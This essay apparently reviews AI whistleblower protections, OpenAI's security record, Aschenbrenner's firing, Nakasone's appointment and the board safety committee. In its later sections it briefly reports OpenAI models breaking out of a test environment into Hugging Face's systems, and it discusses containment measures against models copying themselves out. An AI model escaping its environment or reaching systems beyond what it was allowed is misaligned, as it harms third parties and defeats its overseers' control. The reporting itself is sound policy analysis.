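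He softened the position by distinguishing between being fired, losing equity and being sued for damages. He thought it "highly reasonable" to ask that nobody be sued or blackballed for sounding the alarm. This would help people who could survive losing a job but not a lawsuit. It is hard to reconcile with his view that no promise not to retaliate is credible, although a company can put a promise not to sue in a contract that a court can read. It would be much harder to prove that an employer had quietly warned others against hiring someone.

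Mowshowitz also raised the possibility that nobody would hire safety researchers who threatened to leak. According to AIWI, several of the letter's named signatories still work in the field: Saunders and Ziegler are at Anthropic, Nanda leads a research team at Google DeepMind, Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center and Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project. Their careers are weak evidence against his concern, though, because they asked for a right to disclose secrets and are not known to have used one.

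### What the companies have adopted

The ban on non-disparagement agreements has made the most progress. Anthropic, which had used similar terms in severance agreements, said in July 2024 that it had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave only Anthropic 10 out of 10 in the January 2026 edition of its index, for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each got 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers got zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

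OpenAI has gone furthest in publishing its rules for raising concerns, with a three-page policy in October 2024 and a 13-page revision on 12 January 2026. The revision treats AI safety as a separate category, covering anything from misleading model outputs to breaches of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can report anonymously through the hotline or go to any government authority without telling the company. The compliance team may pass a concern to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

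The policy gives staff less than the signatories asked for. Employees have no direct route to the board committee, and no independent organisation receives reports. OpenAI says its review of a safety concern checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information, and is not a formal investigation. An employee could therefore learn that the right people had considered the danger and decided to go ahead.

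OpenAI also lists media leaks as misconduct. When it announced the policy, OpenAI wrote that revealing trade secrets "remains prohibited" for current and former employees, apart from legally protected disclosures, and gave national security as a reason. This effectively rejects the letter's fourth principle. Yet OpenAI's appendix for the European Union describes a similar protection. EU law may protect people who go public after a report has not led to appropriate action in time, or who reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. This protection is narrower than the letter's proposal because it concerns possible breaches of EU law, but European legislators evidently did not think it crazy to protect public disclosure as a last resort.

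AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI is a campaigning non-profit with Kokotajlo among its supporters, which makes its praise more convincing. Its main doubt is whether staff could enforce the promise not to retaliate, since American employment contracts usually let a company dismiss people at will. Anthropic had published a narrower policy on breaches of its safety commitments, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published nothing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it kept its policy private because it "only applies to xAI employees".

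Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is keeping such a promise. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The three researchers it fired that October also dispute its reasons.

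### What the law now protects

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first major American law to address the gap. It protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a catastrophic risk, even if their company has broken no law. It makes retaliation easier to prove by shifting the burden of proof, and lets courts order a company to stop retaliating. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, give whistleblowers monthly updates and report to directors every quarter. AIWI could not find commitments to the monthly updates or quarterly reports in OpenAI's policy, though the company may be doing both in practice.

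According to Sayidali and colleagues, the law covers only dangers that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Microsoft's unapproved test in India would probably not have qualified, nor would most worries about a chatbot's effect on children. The protection is also aimed at staff whose work involves critical safety risks, so an engineer who discovers a problem by chance may not be covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics wanted.

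Most states protect only reports of lawbreaking, but New York is the exception. In September 2026 its attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe as well as illegal practices, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further than California's law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, a standard that already applies to federal government employees. It would also void agreements that waive these rights, prevent companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration, and award double back pay to people who win their cases.

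Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with a recent incident. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them. Under Grassley's bill, the employee would have had a good case without having to show that anyone had broken a law or that 50 people might be hurt. The three writers, including Koch, who also leads AIWI, want Congress to strengthen the bill further.

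The act has not passed. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors too. In mid-October the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the act. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections, but would restrict state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Depending on the final wording, employees could gain federal protection but lose some of the protection California gave them.

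These American measures all focus on reports to employers or the government. This is close to what Mowshowitz wanted in 2024, which was a confidential route to someone with the power to act. An American employee who publishes confidential information because that route has failed still relies largely on Mowshowitz's honour system.

### Mowshowitz's view in 2026

Mowshowitz has become harsher about OpenAI's safety culture. In April 2026 he titled a section of *OpenAI #16* "Superalignment Was Always Fake" and accused the company of trying to make people forget the 20% promise and how badly it was broken. The heading goes too far, because the team did publish research and his evidence concerns the computing power OpenAI promised the team.

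He also called the investigation that followed Altman's firing and return "mostly fake". As he read the New Yorker's reporting, the investigation looked for narrow criminal wrongdoing and ended without a published report, although the question had been whether people could trust Altman. He thought Altman had played up AI's dangers when that helped with recruiting and fundraising, and played them down once it no longer did. He guessed that Altman had stayed candid about the risks for longer than was good for business, but allowed that Altman might have been following his incentives all along.

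## Security at OpenAI: Aschenbrenner's dismissal and Nakasone's appointment

The right to warn letter asked AI companies to give staff a safe way to raise concerns with the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, said OpenAI fired him for taking a memo about weak security to its board. He told the story on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024, and Mowshowitz summarised it in *OpenAI #8*. That month, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), to its board to improve its security.

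### Aschenbrenner's account

In the memo, Aschenbrenner warned that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and research secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. He said the company did not respond. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to the board. The human resources department then gave him a formal warning for sending it and told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

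OpenAI later went through his communications and questioned him. By his account, the questions covered his views on safety and security, the Superalignment team's loyalty to the company, and what he had done during the November board crisis. He had not signed the staff letter calling on the board to resign. He agreed that the directors should go, but objected that the letter did not demand an independent board to replace them.

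OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking. About six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI objected to a line about "planning for AGI in 2027-2028", which he said was the team's public position. It called him unforthcoming because he could not remember whom he had shared the document with. It also complained that he had told a think tank and a friend that AGI would probably become a government project. He said several dozen former colleagues had confirmed that such conversations were normal. He also said OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason for "a firing and not a warning". He then refused to sign the exit papers, giving up equity worth nearly $1 million.

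Mowshowitz warned readers that this was only Aschenbrenner's side, but he had seen no denial more than a week after the podcast. He wrote that if the account was true and complete, the leak was at best a pretext and OpenAI had retaliated against a whistleblower. That is a fair reading of the account, but he also speculated beyond it. He presumed that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner just before his first equity vested in order to gain leverage over him, which only the timing supports. He also thought it highly plausible that the affair had helped drive out Leike and Sutskever. Leike complained about security when he resigned, but he did not mention the dismissal.

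### The 2023 breach and OpenAI's reply

On 4 July 2024, the New York Times revealed a breach that OpenAI had kept from the public, which made some of the story easier to check. The Star republished the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two anonymous sources said a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed it. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

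Executives told staff about the hack in April 2023. They decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They thought the hacker was acting privately, knew of no link to any other country's government, and did not tell the FBI. According to the Times, this was the incident Aschenbrenner had alluded to on the podcast.

In the same article, Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. So the cause of the dismissal is now in dispute, and Mowshowitz's June remark about the lack of denials is out of date. But in the statement the Times published, Bourgeois did not deny the formal warning, the questions about loyalty or the remark about the memo.

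The two versions may conflict less than they seem to. If OpenAI had already warned Aschenbrenner over the memo, the alleged leak would have counted as a second offence. The company could then say it fired him for leaking, and he could say he would have kept his job if he had not written to the board. Even on this reading, OpenAI held it against him that he had warned its board about security.

Other details count against Mowshowitz's version. He inferred that OpenAI had an active policy of hiding critical information from its board, but executives told the board about the breach, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). If Aschenbrenner sent his memo soon after staff learned of the breach, OpenAI waited about a year to fire him. By then he had also shared the brainstorming document and declined to sign the staff letter, so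 the company had other reasons, good or bad, to want him gone.

Mowshowitz called the charge of racism totally absurd. OpenAI had some reason to be careful, since the law forbids it to turn people away because of their nationality, and fear of Chinese spies can easily become suspicion of Chinese colleagues. But naming a foreign government as a threat is normal in security work, and without the text of the memo outsiders can't tell whether Aschenbrenner did anything more than that. The breach supports Aschenbrenner's concern about security, since a hacker apparently working alone had obtained the kind of research secrets he wanted OpenAI to protect.

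### Nakasone joins the board

OpenAI announced Nakasone's appointment on 13 June 2024. President Trump had chosen him in 2018 to run both the NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, and US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks. He kept both posts under President Biden and retired in February 2024, according to Fortune's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024).

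In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) said protecting its supercomputers, model weights and customers' data was central to its mission. It also expected Nakasone to help it understand how AI could defend hospitals, schools and banks against cyberattacks. He would first join the board's Safety and Security Committee.

That committee was 16 days old. OpenAI (2024) had set it up on 28 May to advise the full board on critical safety and security decisions, and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Its first members were four directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, and five senior employees, including Matt Knight, the head of security. Altman was therefore helping to review decisions he was responsible for as chief executive. The committee could only make recommendations.

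Many people reacted with alarm to Nakasone's appointment. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013 to expose mass surveillance, wrote that there was "only one reason" to appoint an NSA director and called it a betrayal of "every person on earth" (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision to put a former NSA director*). *AI #69* quotes others who agreed, including one who claimed the US government now fully controlled ChatGPT. Several people replied that another obvious reason was OpenAI's need for expert help protecting its weights and research secrets.

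Snowden is wrong that there could be only one reason for appointing Nakasone. A board seat would also be an odd way to spy on users, because directors do not normally handle customers' data and American agencies can already compel companies to hand it over, often in secret. A former NSA chief might be more sympathetic to such demands than other directors, but that is a much smaller worry than government control of ChatGPT.

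Dan Elton, one of the people Mowshowitz quotes in Nakasone's favour, wrote that the NSA seemed "pretty good at cybersecurity", then added that he had just learned it was behind the "WannaCry" hacking tool. Mowshowitz did not correct him. WannaCry was ransomware, which locks victims' files and demands payment. The NSA did not make it, but its creators built it around an exploit, a means of attacking a software flaw, stolen from the agency. The attack came in 2017, the year before Nakasone became director. The theft still weakens the argument somewhat, since the NSA had failed to protect a dangerous exploit of its own.

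### Whether the appointment was good news

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI might have appointed Nakasone to improve its security, reassure people or win government contracts. He also thought the government might have insisted on the appointment, which would be good if it wanted to secure OpenAI's secrets and bad if it wanted to steal them. He concluded that the appointment was mostly good news, because OpenAI "desperately needs to improve its cybersecurity". He called it a "bonus" if people now thought OpenAI was acting like a villain, because he shared that view.

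OpenAI could have had all of these motives. A company that wants defence contracts has to show officials that it can keep secrets, so better security and a trusted general both help. OpenAI has since signed a contract with the Pentagon, and in November 2026 it hired Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, to advise on national security. Both fit the contracts theory but don't establish why the company chose Nakasone in 2024. Mowshowitz's conclusion does not depend on the motive, because a director appointed for show could still improve security.

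It does depend on how bad the security was. A week later, in *AI #70* (2024), he discussed *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND. The report described 38 ways to steal a model's weights and sorted attackers into five classes, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations. It also defined five security levels, one for each class. A company at level 3, for example, should be able to stop attackers in class 3 but not class 4.

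Level 2 means following industry best practice in everything, which Mowshowitz thought few companies manage. Level 3 adds serious protection against insiders, and levels 4 and 5 are expensive and slow down research. RAND urged companies to give fewer people access to the weights, keep all copies on a few monitored systems, and pay outside experts to attack their defences. It thought companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year, but found they had not yet fully done so.

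Mowshowitz called the leading labs "dramatically insecure" and wrote that all 38 methods would work "right now". RAND's report supports the first claim better than the second, because it did not grade OpenAI or any other company. He wrote that a full-scale state attack on any lab would almost certainly succeed, but that this was fine for now as long as the labs began preparing for when their models became more valuable. That same month, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, similarly told the Times that the theft of the company's latest model would probably not be hugely harmful.

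He was more critical of limiting access to a few dozen people, some of whom might be spies or victims of blackmail. He wrote that "you have no plan" if dozens of people must all stay uncompromised. If 30 people have access, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of being compromised by a bribe, a threat or a hacker, the chance that at least one is compromised in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. With 10 people, it is just under 10%. Cutting access therefore helps a great deal, though he is right that a company can't rely on it alone.

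OpenAI did need better security, but one director could do only a limited amount to improve it. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists Nakasone as working five hours a week, with $99,030 in pay from related organisations. The form gives the same hours for every outside director, so the figure is probably nominal. Over a full year, it would come to about six and a half working weeks. In that time a director can question the head of security, press for more funding and insist on outside tests, but employees still have to do nearly everything on RAND's list. Mowshowitz's modest claim that the appointment was "a way to start down the path" is reasonable.

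Nakasone's appointment is reasonable only for security. Protecting the weights stops criminals and foreign governments from copying a model and removing its safeguards. It does not stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model, or help anyone control an AI system smarter than people, which was the Superalignment team's job. Nakasone's military career did not make him an expert on controlling such systems. The new committee reviews decisions, so it cannot replace a team that did research, although Fortune's report said it "replaces" the earlier safety team.

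The two kinds of work overlap. Mowshowitz pointed out that some of RAND's long-term measures, such as isolated networks and physical limits on how much data can leave them, resemble what a company would do to stop a model from copying itself to the outside world.

### The committee since 2024

The committee soon became more independent. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies AI safety, joined the board and the committee in 2024. Altman left the committee later that year, and Kolter became its chair. OpenAI adopted the committee's recommendations in five areas, including independent governance and stronger security. The company's tax return, which Altman signed, describes the committee as independent when OpenAI formed it in May 2024, although he was then a member.

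In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's oversight a central part of their agreements to let OpenAI restructure. The committee belongs to the non-profit and can halt the release of a model. In *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, but declined to say whether it had ever used them. He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for delays twice, and that its requests for more information had held up models on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back, but gave no details that would show whether the committee had ever imposed a delay that cost the company much.

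Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, reviewed the arrangement in September 2026 and found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had any dedicated staff. It also complained that Kolter was still the only non-profit director who did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI had promised a second such director within a year of the restructuring (OpenAI, *Our structure*). The two directors it added that July, the bank chiefs David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

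Later in September the OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He will be only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to fill the missing place. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has expertise that Nakasone lacks. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these estimates were subjective.

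Nakasone was still on the board and the committee in August 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy. He has also founded an institute for national defence at Vanderbilt University. His impact at OpenAI is hard to judge because the committee keeps its proceedings confidential. Kolter described the two formal delays but did not reveal what part, if any, Nakasone played in them.

### OpenAI's security record since 2024

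Three weeks after Nakasone joined, OpenAI had to fix a flaw in its ChatGPT app for Mac by encrypting users' conversations (Fortune, 2024). The mistake was embarrassing but had little to do with espionage.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious failure, in which its own models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Not For Private Gain argues that the break-in was foreseeable, because staff had noticed suspicious activity weeks earlier. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they told the committee, though OpenAI says the committee will oversee its investigation. The break-in made the overlap that Mowshowitz had noticed a practical problem, since OpenAI needed strong security to contain its own models as well as to keep intruders out.

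In August OpenAI announced that it would slow its training while it adopted new safeguards, because its next model, Astra, had reached what the company considered a critical level of hacking ability. Astra's safeguards included isolated test environments, more monitoring and stronger protection of the weights, much as RAND had recommended two years before. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising controls that its Preparedness Framework was supposed to set out before any model became that capable.

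Research secrets may be harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a spy may need only a short conversation to learn one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them. The hacker in 2023 found such secrets in a staff forum. If a foreign government has done the same since, the public may never find out. National security experts told RAND in 2024 that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.
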